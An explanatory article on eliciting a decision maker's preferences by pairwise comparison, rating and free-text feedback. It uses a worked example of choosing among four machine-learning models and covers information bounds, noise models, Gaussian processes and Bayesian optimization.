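# Eliciting a decision maker's preferences in words, by pairwise comparison and by rating

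## The decision maker, the utility function and the three ways of asking

Preference elicitation means finding out how much a person values each of several possible outcomes. It matters most when someone or something else has to act for that person. A system that chooses for a user has to estimate what the user would have chosen, even in cases the user has never considered. It can ask which of two outcomes is better, ask for a score, or let the user write freely and have a language model turn the text into numbers. These formats differ in what they reveal, how reliable the answers are and how much work they take.

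### Outcomes and utilities

The *decision maker* is the person whose preferences the system has to learn. An *outcome* is anything the decision maker can judge, such as a set of measurements (its attributes), a text or an image. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up in machine learning, in which the decision maker associates each outcome *y* with a hidden number *u* = *g*(*y*). The *utility function* *g* gives higher numbers to outcomes the decision maker prefers. The number is hidden because people can rarely write *g* down, though they can answer questions about outcomes they are shown.

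Suppose an engineer must choose one of four trained machine-learning models to deploy, based on accuracy in percent and delay in milliseconds. The engineer's true utility is accuracy minus 0.05 times delay, minus 10 more if the delay exceeds 200 milliseconds. The system has no access to this formula, and the engineer could not state it either.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Delay (ms) | True utility | Place in the order | Possible rating, 1 to 7 |
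|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 120 | 86 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 90 | 60 | 87 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 87 | 40 | 85 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 95 | 300 | 70 | 4 | 2 |

Model D is the most accurate and much the worst: its delay costs it 15 points, and crossing the limit costs it another 10.

Some preferences cannot be represented by a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that numbers can represent someone's ordering of a finite set of options only if the ordering is complete (the person can compare any two options, ties included) and transitive (if they rank B at least as high as A, and A at least as high as C, they also rank B at least as high as C). An engineer who prefers B to A, A to C and C to B violates transitivity, and no numbers fit these preferences because B's would have to be higher than A's, A's higher than C's, and C's higher than B's. The best-known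 argument that such preferences are irrational is the money pump, in which the engineer pays a little to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and ends up back with A and less money. Some philosophers reply that different features stand out in different pairings, so speed may decide one comparison and safety another. Completeness is even more doubtful, because people sometimes have no view, and most software makes no allowance for this. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026, written in 2022) lists nine methods that learn from people's ratings, choices or rankings, of which one allows for ties and none allows for "I don't know".

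### Which is better, and by how much

*Ordinal* information shows which outcome is better, and *cardinal* information also shows by how much. The order B, A, C, D is ordinal, and the numbers 4, 3, 2, 1 represent it just as well as 87, 86, 85, 70.

The order of the four models is enough to pick the best one, but not to choose between options that involve chance. Suppose a fifth option is an unreliable installation that performs like B half the time and like D the other half, and the alternative is C for certain. The average of the rank numbers 4 and 1 is 2.5, which is higher than C's 2. The average of the true utilities is 78.5, well below C's 85, so a system that used ranks would choose the wrong option. Averages of ordinal numbers have no meaning, because stretching the numbers can reverse the result without changing the order.

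Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to measure the distances. The worst model, D, has utility 0 and the best, B, has utility 1. The engineer then says what chance of getting B, and otherwise D, would make a gamble as attractive as having C for sure. If the engineer judges a gamble by its average utility, the answer is 15/17, so C lies about 88 percent of the way from D to B. For A, the answer is 16/17.

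We could have used any two numbers in place of 0 and 1 for the two ends, as long as B got the higher one, and they would also have fixed the numbers for A and C. If *u* is a cardinal utility function for someone, then so is *u′* = *a*·*u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The zero point and the unit are conventions, but the ratios between gaps are the same on every such scale, so the drop from C to D is always 15 times the drop from B to A.

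A utility of 85 does not mean "good", since adding 1,000 to every utility would change nothing. Utility levels also can't be compared across people. Two engineers might give identical answers to every question above even though the first thinks B is excellent and the second thinks it is only the best of several bad options. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) learned scores for the behaviour of simulated robots from people's comparisons. Those comparisons didn't determine the scores' zero point, so the paper shifted the scores to an average of zero before using them.

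### A question and an answer in each format

A *pairwise comparison* is an answer to the question of which of two outcomes is better. The engineer is asked whether to deploy A, at 92 percent and 120 milliseconds, or B, at 90 percent and 60 milliseconds, and answers "B". Two more answers, A over C and C over D, complete the order if the engineer's preferences are transitive, but the sizes of the gaps between outcomes remain unknown. A system can learn somewhat more by assuming a form for the utility function. If utility is accuracy minus some constant times delay, then B over A and A over C together imply that a point of accuracy is worth between 16 and 30 milliseconds. But the system can't infer the 200-millisecond limit from the three answers, because D would come last even without a penalty at any exchange rate between accuracy and delay in that range.

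A *rating* is a score for one outcome on a fixed scale. The engineer rates B 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the ratings of A, B, C and D may well be 6, 6, 6 and 2. These four ratings show that D is far behind the others, which the comparisons did not show. But they don't distinguish among A, B and C, the outcomes the engineer actually has to choose among. The size of the gap between D and the others is also less certain than it looks, because nobody has established that the step from 2 to 3 means as much to the engineer as the step from 5 to 6.

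*Free-text feedback* consists of goals, reasons, limits or criticisms in the decision maker's own words. Asked what matters in the choice, the engineer may write, "over 200 is unusable; below that, 20 milliseconds is worth a point of accuracy". This gives the exact exchange rate between delay and accuracy, which also applies to models that do not exist yet. For example, a model with 93 percent accuracy and a delay of 150 milliseconds has a utility of 85.5, between those of A and C, whereas the three comparisons do not settle whether it beats C. However, "unusable" overstates the 10-point penalty. A system that took the word literally would reject a 99-percent model with a delay of 210 milliseconds in favour of a 75-percent model with a delay of 20, although the engineer's true utility is 78.5 for the first and 74 for the second.

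Before a program can calculate with free-text feedback, a language model, called the *translator model*, has to turn the text into labels, scores or weights. A *label* is one machine-readable judgement, such as "B is better than A". The person also gives a label directly with every comparison.

A sentence can cover more than a rating or a comparison because it can describe a feature, such as delay in general, rather than particular options. In their paper on *RLHF-Blender*, a tool for collecting several kinds of feedback, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) call feedback about features descriptive. They define a rating as a judgement of a single target and a comparison as a relative judgement of two or more. The boundaries are not strict, since one can also ask people to rank five options at once, or to rank options and give the distances between them. Ou and colleagues tested six interfaces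 with 360 people, who judged text summaries and image colours, and recommend showing several options together and letting people express how far apart they are.

The formats entered the field at different times. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to build a scale for qualities such as the excellence of handwriting from judgments of "better" and "worse" alone. He used the fact that people contradict themselves about the same pair on different occasions. The more often an observer picks one specimen over another, the further apart the two are on the scale. Thurstone's method required a lot of arithmetic. Rensis Likert's method of 1932 had people mark how far they agreed with a statement, and its simplest version scored the replies from 1 to 5. Ferguson (1941), in *A Study of the Likert Technique of Attitude Scale Construction*, reports that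 these scores correlated at 0.99 with those from a more elaborate scoring rule, and that Likert argued his method was equally valid and took much less labour. Multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision analysis that took shape mainly in the 1970s, broke outcomes into attributes, measured a utility for each and combined them with weights, usually over a long interview. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, early systems took numerical rewards from people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) dates the turn to comparisons to 2011, when two groups independently proposed using them. Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to Atari games and simulated robots in 2017. The latest addition is the use of language models to interpret free text.

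### Information, consistency and cost

A format's information per answer, measured in bits, is how much one answer narrows down the possible utility functions. More is better if other things are equal, but they seldom are, because an informative answer may be unreliable or tiring to give.

Consistency covers both whether people give the same answer when asked again and whether their answers fit together. Ou and colleagues describe ratings as prone to drift, so that a 6 late in a session may not mean what it meant at the start. They describe comparisons as prone to circles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They also raise the harder problem that people may change their goal as they see more options. The usual methods treat such a reversal as noise around a fixed utility function, even when the person has learned something new, as when an engineer discovers halfway through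 that users hate waiting.

Answering questions takes the person time and effort. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two short video clips, and a whole experiment used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. There is no comparable general figure for writing a one-sentence answer. Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that the effort of answering an open question depends on the question, while the effort of rating or comparing depends on how many attributes the outcomes have and how complicated the person's preferences are. The number of answers is therefore a poor measure of the work involved. Effort also affects consistency, because people may give incomplete or inaccurate feedback when the task demands too much of them, as Metz and colleagues note.

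Many studies use a *simulated decision maker* instead of a person. This is a program or language model that answers from a utility function known to the experimenter. Christiano and colleagues used both people and simulated decision makers. On their simulated robot tasks, human answers were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient, except on one task where human answers were more useful because people had been told to prefer robots that stood upright. Each human result there comes from a single run. Kobalczyk and colleagues simulated every decision maker, using a language model to write replies from a description of the true utility function. Tests with simulated decision makers can show whether a method recovers a known utility function, but they don't measure how tired or bored a person would be, or how often that person would give a vaguer answer.

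### Estimating the rest, and choosing what to try

In every format, the answers cover only a handful of outcomes, and the system has to estimate the utility of the others. A common tool for this is the *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from limited data and measures the uncertainty of each estimate. It works like a huge collection of smooth surfaces above a map whose axes are accuracy and delay. Each answer gives more weight to the surfaces that fit it. At any point on the map, the average height of the surfaces is the estimated utility and their spread is the uncertainty. After the decision maker has judged A, B, C and D, the spread would be small at 91 percent and 90 milliseconds, halfway between A and B, and large at 99 percent and 600 milliseconds. The method handles sudden drops like the one at 200 milliseconds badly, because the usual versions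 assume that similar outcomes have similar utilities.

The data can be preferences instead of scores. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) describes both the ordinary case, with numerical observations, and the case where the hidden function must be inferred from preferences alone. The second case needs a *response model*, the assumed probability of each answer given the person's utilities. Under a reasonable response model, the engineer would choose B over A only somewhat more often than not, and C over D nearly always.

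*Bayesian optimization* is a search method that uses such a model to choose which option to try next when each trial is slow or expensive. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends it for functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate and have fewer than 20 inputs. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. The model predicts the result of each possible experiment. A rule called the acquisition function then picks one, balancing options that already look good against options whose results are uncertain. Someone runs the experiment, and the result updates the model. The cycle repeats until the result is good enough or the budget runs out.

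The engineer's four models fit this scheme because each came from a training run with particular settings, such as the learning rate (how large a step the training takes at each update). The search involves two unknown functions, *f* and *g*. An experiment shows which outcome *y* = *f*(*x*) the settings *x* produce, and only the engineer can judge how good that outcome is, *g*(*y*). The aim is to find the settings that make *g*(*f*(*x*)) as large as possible, and every round uses up a training run and some of the engineer's patience. Knowing which estimates are still uncertain helps to save both. Another question about D would now yield almost nothing, while a question about a model close to B could still change which settings to try next.

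## How much one answer can reveal

A system can often work out before asking a question that it is not worth the decision maker's time. To do this, it needs a list of utility functions the person might have and a prediction of how someone with each function would answer. If the predictions are all the same, the answer will not rule out any of the functions.

### Bits

One bit of information halves the number of equally likely candidates, and three bits cut it to an eighth. On average, an answer can't provide more information than its *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the possible answers, where *p* is each answer's probability. It is highest when all the answers are equally likely, and then equals log₂ of their number. A comparison without ties therefore provides at most 1 bit, a rating from 1 to 7 at most 2.81 bits, and a ranking of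 four options, which has 24 possible orders, at most 4.58 bits. Four comparisons together provide at most 4 bits, so they can't always sort four options.

Most questions yield less information than the maximum their answers could carry. Suppose an engineer's utility is accuracy minus a deduction for delay, with a 10-point penalty beyond some limit, and the system has four possible values for the rate of deduction and four for the limit. That gives 16 equally likely candidates, so identifying the right one takes 4 bits. Each cell below gives the order of the four models, best first, under one candidate. The true candidate has a rate of 20 milliseconds and a limit of 200.

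| A point of accuracy is worth | Limit 100 ms | Limit 200 ms | Limit 250 ms | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | B C A D | B C A D | B C A D | B C A D |
| 20 ms | B C A D | B A C D | B A C D | B A C D |
| 40 ms | B C A D | A B C D | A B C D | A B D C |
| 80 ms | B C D A | A B C D | A B C D | D A B C |

Ten of the 16 candidates rank B above A and the rest rank A above B, so comparing the two gives 0.95 bits on average. The candidates split 14 to 2 on C and D, so that comparison gives 0.54 bits. A full ranking gives 2.23 bits, less than half the maximum for 24 possible orders, because the candidates produce only six of them. No judgement of these four models can distinguish a limit of 200 from one of 250, because no model has a delay between those values.

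A few bits may still be enough to identify the best option. If the engineer prefers B to A, ten candidates remain, a gain of only 0.68 bits, but B ranks first in all ten, so the system can stop asking. In *On Bits and Bandits*, Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024) count information about which option is best rather than about everything unknown. They prove that when a learner can gather only a limited number of bits, its worst-case losses have a floor inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so four times as many bits halve the floor.

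### What noise takes away

People sometimes pick the option they like less, through haste or inattention. Because of this noise, an answer would still have some entropy even if the utility function were known. The expected information in an answer, its *mutual information* with the utility function, is the answer's entropy minus this remaining entropy.

If the engineer answers a comparison wrongly 20 percent of the time, the noise is −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.72 bits, so the answer can provide at most 0.28 bits. For A against B on the grid, these errors reduce the information from 0.95 bits to 0.26. Three answers about the same pair provide 0.59 bits in total, which is less than three times 0.28. This total assumes independent errors, but someone who misread the delay figure the first time may well misread it again.

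Fano's inequality, which Shufaro and colleagues use in their proofs, gives the minimum error rate for a given number of bits. If *N* candidates are equally likely and the answers provide *I* bits, the system picks the wrong candidate with probability at least 1 − (*I* + 1)/log₂ *N*. With 1,000 candidates and 18 comparisons, each with a 20 percent chance of a wrong answer, the answers provide at most 5 bits and the system will pick the wrong candidate at least 40 percent of the time.

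A fixed error rate is a simplification, because people make more mistakes on close calls. The Bradley–Terry model, which is commonly used for such choices, gives the probability of choosing B over A as σ(*u*(B) − *u*(A)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) is an S-shaped curve. The probit model uses the cumulative normal curve instead. If *u* is measured in points, the engineer picks B over A 73 percent of the time and almost never picks D over C. The choice of C over D therefore reveals little about the size of the gap, since the engineer would choose C almost as reliably if the gap were 10 points instead of 15.

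Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, study this problem using a constant κ, equal to 1 divided by the slope of the curve at the most lopsided pair. The slope is how much the answer's probability changes relative to a small change in the gap. For evenly matched options, 1 divided by the slope is 4. If utilities run from −5 to 5, κ exceeds 22,000. Earlier guarantees for learning from comparisons often worsened in proportion to κ, which made comparisons look like a very poor substitute for numerical scores.

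Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that comparisons need not be so inefficient. Their algorithm picks both options together, favouring pairs that look good and whose difference is still uncertain. As it closes in on the best options, it compares near-equals, where the curve is steepest. The main term of its accumulated loss no longer contains κ, which appears only in a term that matters less over time. They conclude that learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. The result concerns rates of learning and assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry model, but it is a good reason not to dismiss comparisons because of their 1-bit ceiling.

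### A noisy rating

The same subtraction works for a 7-point rating. Suppose the engineer gives the intended score 80 percent of the time and otherwise gives an adjacent score, with both neighbours equally likely if there are two. If all seven intended scores are equally common, the rating has an entropy of 2.80 bits. Subtracting the 0.86 bits due to noise leaves 1.94 bits of information about the intended score.

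But people seldom use a scale evenly. Suppose half of the outcomes deserve a 6, a quarter a 5, an eighth a 7 and an eighth a 4. A rating then provides only 1.75 bits without errors. With the same errors as before, it provides 0.99 bits, about as much as one error-free comparison between two options that the system predicts are equally likely to be chosen. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, point out that this bunching does the most harm near the top of the scale, where many good items share the maximum score, because these are the items a recommender system most needs to distinguish.

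The information in real ratings is close to this estimate. *How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) used data from people who had rated the same films twice. The underlying preference could not be observed, but under two assumptions, a rating provides at least as much information about the preference as it does about the person's other rating of the same film.

| Scale | Ceiling (bits) | Estimate from repeated ratings (bits) |
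|---|---|---|
| 2-point | 1 | 0.423 |
| 6-point | 2.58 | 0.825 |
| 10-point | 3.32 | 0.813 |

Going from six points to ten added no information. The estimates assume that the preference stayed the same and that nothing else linked the two ratings, so they are too high if people remembered their first score. Kluver and colleagues also combined the estimates with timings from another study and got 0.11 bits per second for the 2-point scale and 0.19 for the 10-point scale. A 2-point rating, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, is quicker to give, but not by enough to make up for the information it leaves out. The researchers had not yet randomly assigned users to different scales, an experiment that would settle the matter.

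### Every answer as a choice from a set

Comparing a click with a sentence requires a response model that covers both. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating all feedback as a choice from a set. In a comparison, the set is the two outcomes on the screen. For text, it is everything the person might have written instead. Utilities belong to outcomes and not to sentences, so the model also needs a *grounding function*, ψ, which links each possible choice to outcomes. "Avoid the rug", said to a robot, is linked to all the paths that miss the rug. The probability of choosing *c* is then

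P(*c*) = exp(β·*u*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β·*u*(ψ(*c′*))),

where the sum runs over every choice *c′* in the set and β expresses how reliably the person picks the better one. With two outcomes this is the Bradley–Terry model again.

The formula can be used to calculate the mutual information of each format in advance and to request the most informative one, or the most informative for the effort it takes. Jeon and colleagues tested a simplified version on simulated navigation tasks, with simulated decision makers who never erred. They tested comparisons and demonstrations (in which the person shows the robot a whole path), but not text. Demonstrations were the better choice at first, when the system had little information, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

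A system can also learn from what someone could have said but didn't. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have said so. However, the system can't observe which alternatives the person considered. The engineer's "over 200" means 200 if the engineer considered every value, but it may stand for any limit between 150 and 250 if the engineer was thinking in round hundreds. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the alternatives can lead to wrong conclusions about the utilities.

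### Why text has no fixed ceiling

The engineer wrote, "over 200 is unusable; below that, 20 milliseconds is worth a point of accuracy". Taken at face value, this identifies one cell of the grid and so gives all 4 bits. It also distinguishes a limit of 200 from one of 250, which no judgement of the four models could do. With 100 possible rates and 100 possible limits, there would be 10,000 candidates and the same sentence would give 13.3 bits, while a comparison would still give at most 1. The information a written answer can give is limited only by how much the system doesn't know and how many different things the person might have written.

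A written answer can also provide no information, as with "It should be fast but still accurate", which fits all 16 candidates. How much information a sentence provides depends on who reads it. A reader that understands the limit but not the exchange rate is left with four candidates, so it gets 2 bits from a 4-bit sentence. A translator model that finds the right candidate 80 percent of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other 15 at random, provides 2.5 bits, nine times as much as a comparison with the same error rate.

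That calculation assumes that the mistakes are random and that the system knows how common they are. If the grid also includes two penalty sizes, 10 points and 100, there are 32 candidates, and a system that takes "unusable" literally chooses 100 every time. It appears to have gained 5 bits, but it has ruled out the true utility function.

One sentence can also settle many comparisons, as Kobalczyk and colleagues note. They use a language model to turn the text into pairwise labels for outcomes the system has already observed. Twenty outcomes form 190 pairs, but labels derived from the same sentence are not independent. A complete order of 20 outcomes contains at most about 61 bits, rather than 190, and if the model misunderstood the sentence, many of the labels will be wrong together.

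### Ruling out hypotheses

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of this process. A learner tries an option *a* and receives feedback *o* in words, but never sees a reward. It has a set of *hypotheses*, such as "20 milliseconds per point, limit 200, penalty 10". Each one fully determines how good every option is and what feedback that option would produce. A *verifier* compares each hypothesis η with the feedback and returns a loss ℓ(*a*, *o*, η) between 0 and 1, where 0 means consistent. The verifier works by elimination. If the engineer rejects D because it is over the limit, the verifier rules out "no limit" but doesn't identify which of the limits is right.

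The number of hypotheses is a poor measure of how hard preferences are to elicit, because one remark may eliminate thousands. Xu and colleagues instead use the *transfer eluder dimension*, the length of the longest sequence of options in which, for each option, two hypotheses can fit the feedback on the earlier options and still disagree noticeably about that option's value. If the dimension is small, feedback on a few options settles the value of the rest.

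In symbols, let *r*(*a*, η) be the reward of option *a* under hypothesis η. Let *e*(*a*; η, η′) be the average loss of η on feedback that η′ produces, minus the smallest average loss any hypothesis achieves on it. Option *a* depends on earlier options *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ at tolerance ε if, for every pair of hypotheses,

*e*(*a*₁; η, η′) + … + *e*(*a*ₙ; η, η′) ≤ ε² implies |*r*(*a*, η) − *r*(*a*, η′)| ≤ ε.

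The dimension at tolerance ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, no option depends on those before it. The ordinary eluder dimension, which applies to learning from numerical rewards, has differences in reward on both sides of the implication. Here the implication goes from feedback to reward, which is why the name includes "transfer".

The paper's main example is a search for a hidden solution of *L* steps, each chosen from a set *S* of |*S*| possibilities.

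| Feedback on an attempt | Order of the dimension | With 10 possibilities and 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | \|*S*\|^*L* | 100,000 |
| Position of the first error | \|*S*\|·*L* | 50 |
| Correction of the first error | *L* | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

A learner that is told only whether its answer is right or wrong may have to try every combination of steps. If it is told where the first error is, it can work on one step at a time. If it is also given the correction, it doesn't have to guess at that step. A full demonstration shows it every correct step at once.

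The gap is so large partly because the reward is so uninformative. A score that counted the correct steps would let the learner change one step at a time and finish in roughly |*S*|·*L* attempts, without any words. Ratings and comparisons are usually more like that score than like an all-or-nothing reward, so the table is not a reason to expect words to have an exponential advantage over them. Xu and colleagues' more general result is modest. If the verifier can use the feedback to tell apart any two hypotheses that differ in reward, learning from text is no harder than learning from the reward, as measured by the two dimensions.

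A system also can't use the dimension to decide whether to ask for text in a particular case, because nobody can calculate it for a language model. The dimension isn't a lower bound on difficulty either. If the feedback names the best option, the task is trivial, but the dimension can still be infinite because the rewards of the other options remain unknown.

### What the theory asks of a person

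The guarantees depend on three assumptions. One is that the learner knows the reward mapping, so it could work out how good each option is if it had the right hypothesis. For the engineer, this means that some description covers every model that might come up, that "unusable" corresponds to a number, and that the engineer's preferences stay the same throughout. If the mapping is off by up to δ per option, the guarantee allows an extra loss proportional to δ in every round, and more feedback does not remove that loss.

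Another assumption is that the learner has a usable verifier. For this to hold, people have to write sentences that are consistent with some hypotheses and not others, and the learner has to be able to tell which. "This one feels sluggish" might rule out high limits, or it might only describe conditions in the data centre at the time.

The third assumption, unbiased feedback, is the hardest for people to satisfy. It requires the true hypothesis to fit at least as well as any other, averaged over everything the person might say about an option. People can make occasional mistakes, but a consistent bias violates the assumption. Examples include an engineer who always calls a 10-point penalty "unusable", one who is too polite to criticise a colleague's model, and one who is mistaken about their own reasons. The theory allows for a small bias, but the resulting loss grows with the square root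 of that bias. A bias of 0.01 in the verifier's loss can add a loss on the order of 0.1 per round, on a scale where the best possible reward is at most 1.

One consequence of the third assumption is that the true hypothesis should survive the elimination. Xu and colleagues checked this by hand in ten games of Battleship and found the true hypothesis among the language model's hypotheses at 96 percent of the steps. But the feedback in Battleship comes from a program that reports hits and misses without error or exaggeration.

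### Complaints as evidence of constraints

An algorithm can guard against some misreadings by testing its interpretation of feedback before relying on it. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, treat feedback as evidence that an option has violated a requirement. For example, "I wanted something from the 90s" suggests a constraint on the year. Their algorithm, TRACE, shows several options that satisfy the constraint and adopts it only if none of the replies contradicts it. It then looks for the next constraint, moving down a tree in which each level adds one.

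The number of constraints the algorithm must test depends on what the reader can extract from a reply. If the reader can only detect contradictions, the algorithm has to guess constraints blindly, and the number grows roughly with the size of the candidate list. If the reader can also name the violated constraint, the number grows with *K*/*p*, where *K* is the number of true constraints and *p* is the probability that an informative reply yields one the system still lacks. With 60 candidates, three true constraints and *p* = 0.5, the two numbers are 60 and 6, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a film recommendation benchmark, TRACE succeeded in 51 percent of runs when it could only detect contradictions and in 90 percent when it could also name constraints from the same underlying feedback.

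Testing helped a great deal. A version without tests, which adopted every extracted constraint at once, succeeded in at most 23 percent of runs. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the extracted constraints with false ones, TRACE still succeeded in 60 percent of runs, and the version without tests succeeded in 8 percent. These runs used a reliable, rule-based detector of contradictions. Another experiment counted a run as successful if any of its recommendations was right. In that experiment, replacing the detector with a language model cut the success rate of the contradiction-only version from 57 percent to 21 percent.

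The proofs also require that the true constraints are on the candidate list, that the reader never names a false one, and that if a constraint excludes the best options, some reply eventually contradicts it. The last condition is doubtful for the engineer. After writing "over 200 is unusable", the engineer would see only models below 200 milliseconds and might complain about their accuracy, but would have little reason to withdraw the limit. The engineer would therefore never see the 99-percent model at 210 milliseconds, which they would have liked.

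Theory can't establish whether people's sentences meet these conditions. In both papers, the feedback came from games and benchmark programs whose requirements were fixed in advance. Kluver and colleagues could estimate the noise in ratings from existing data on repeated ratings, because two numbers are easy to compare. When someone explains a preference twice in different words, a reader has to decide whether the explanations agree, so the measurement includes the reader's errors.

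## Asking which of two options is better

A system that learns from comparisons repeatedly shows the decision maker two outcomes and asks which is better. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the utility function and uses the new estimate to choose the next pair. When it has no questions left, or when no answer could change the result, it recommends the outcome with the highest expected utility.

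The first pairs are usually random, because the system has nothing to base a choice on yet. In *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022) started with two random pairs per attribute. They studied the engineer's situation, in which experiments are slow and answers are quick, so their system asks a batch of questions between rounds of experiments. It can also ask about hypothetical outcomes, so the engineer doesn't have to wait for a training run to finish. In their simulations, asking all 75 questions after the first round worked about as well as spreading them over three sessions.

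### From choices to utilities

The probit response model of Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, assumes that the person judges each outcome with a random error and picks whichever seems better at that moment. The errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation λ, the noise level. The probability of choosing B over A is then

P(B over A) = Φ((*u*(B) − *u*(A)) / (√2·λ)),

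where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The √2 is there because both judgements contain an error. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, use the logistic curve σ of the Bradley–Terry model, with the gap divided by the noise level:

P(B over A) = σ((*u*(B) − *u*(A))/λ).

With a noise level of 2 points, the engineer's choices would look like this:

| Choice | True gap | Probit | Logistic |
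|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 64% | 62% |
| B over C | 2 | 76% | 73% |
| C over D | 15 | almost 100% | 99.9% |
| B over D | 17 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The two models give similar probabilities for close pairs but very different ones for lopsided pairs. The engineer would pick D over B once in about 4,900 tries under the logistic model and once in a billion under the probit. Neither model accounts well for clicking the wrong button, which is as likely on an easy pair as on a hard one. Lin and colleagues tested their method against this kind of mistake by having simulated decision makers pick the worse option 10 percent of the time.

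A single answer changes the estimates moderately. Suppose the system initially estimates that A and B have equal utility, with a standard deviation of 2 points on each. If the engineer picks B, the probability that B is better rises from 50 to 75 percent under the probit model, and the expected gap in utility rises from 0 to 1.6 points.

With a Gaussian process, the same answer also changes the estimates for similar models. Chu and Ghahramani look for the utilities *u* that minimize

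−Σ ln Φ(*z*ₖ) + ½ *u*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*u*,

where *z*ₖ is the winner's utility minus the loser's in comparison *k*, divided by √2·λ, and the matrix *K* describes how closely the utilities of different outcomes should go together. The left-hand term is large if the estimates make the observed answers improbable. The right-hand term is large if similar outcomes have very different utilities. The sum is convex, so a program can find the minimum reliably, and a normal distribution around that minimum then serves as an approximate measure of the uncertainty. The noise level and the smoothness come from the data too, as the values that make the answers most probable.

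### What the choices capture and lose

How often someone prefers one option to another shows how far apart the two are, provided the gap is small. If the engineer chose B over A in 64 of 100 comparisons, and the noise level was known to be 2, the estimated gap would be about 1 point, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 1.8. If the engineer chose B over D all 100 times, the results would show only that the gap was at least about 5 points.

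If the noise level is unknown, the choice frequencies determine only the ratios between gaps. For example, if people choose B over A 64 percent of the time and B over C 76 percent of the time, B is twice as far above C as it is above A.

All of this information about distance comes from the engineer's inconsistency. An engineer who never erred would choose B over both A and D every time, so the answers would reveal only the order of the options. Chu and Ghahramani's noise-free model assumes this consistency, with a choice having probability 1 if the chosen outcome has the higher utility and 0 if it doesn't.

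No decision maker will answer the same question 100 times, so the Gaussian process pools single answers about many similar pairs. The estimated distances therefore depend on its assumptions about smoothness and on the noise being the same everywhere.

Comparisons also leave out the reasons for a choice. The engineer may have rejected D because every millisecond of delay matters, because 300 milliseconds is over a limit, or because they distrust the team that trained it. The system could separate the first two explanations by asking about models with delays just above and just below 200 milliseconds. It could not identify the third unless someone had recorded the team as an attribute.

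### Choosing the next pair

Lin and colleagues proposed choosing the pair with the highest *expected utility of the best option*, or EUBO:

EUBO(*y*₁, *y*₂) = E[max{*g*(*y*₁), *g*(*y*₂)}].

The expectation is over the system's current uncertainty about the utility function *g*. If the estimates are normally distributed with means μ₁ and μ₂, and the gap between the two utilities has mean Δ = μ₁ − μ₂ and standard deviation *s*, then

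EUBO = μ₂ + Δ·Φ(Δ/*s*) + *s*·φ(Δ/*s*),

where φ is the bell curve. Below are four possible questions. E, F and G are new models, and the errors in the estimates are independent.

| Pair | Estimated utilities | Standard deviations | EUBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | 87 and 86 | 1 and 1 | 87.2 |
| B and E | 87 and 86 | 1 and 4 | 88.2 |
| B and D | 87 and 70 | 1 and 4 | 87.0 |
| F and G | 70 and 70 | 10 and 10 | 75.6 |

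The rule picks B and E because E might be much better than the current favourite. A rule that maximized information, such as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), would pick F and G, whose order is the most uncertain, although neither is likely to be worth deploying.

If the answers contain no errors, the pair with the highest EUBO is the best question to ask when the system has only one question left. Whatever the question, the system would recommend one outcome after each of the two possible answers. Asking the person to choose directly between those two outcomes would do at least as well, because the person would always get the better one. So the best question is a choice between two candidates for the final recommendation, and EUBO measures how good the chosen outcome is expected to be. With probit noise, the chosen question may be worse than the best error-free one by at most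 0.43·λ, or 0.86 points for the engineer.

Rules borrowed from ordinary Bayesian optimization can fail when the data are comparisons. Expected improvement, a popular rule, tends to choose options that may beat the current best, and it avoids showing the current best again once its value is well known. That makes sense when each trial returns a score, but with comparisons the only direct way to find out whether a new option beats the current best is to show them together. Astudillo and colleagues prove that expected improvement can get permanently stuck at a fixed distance from the best option.

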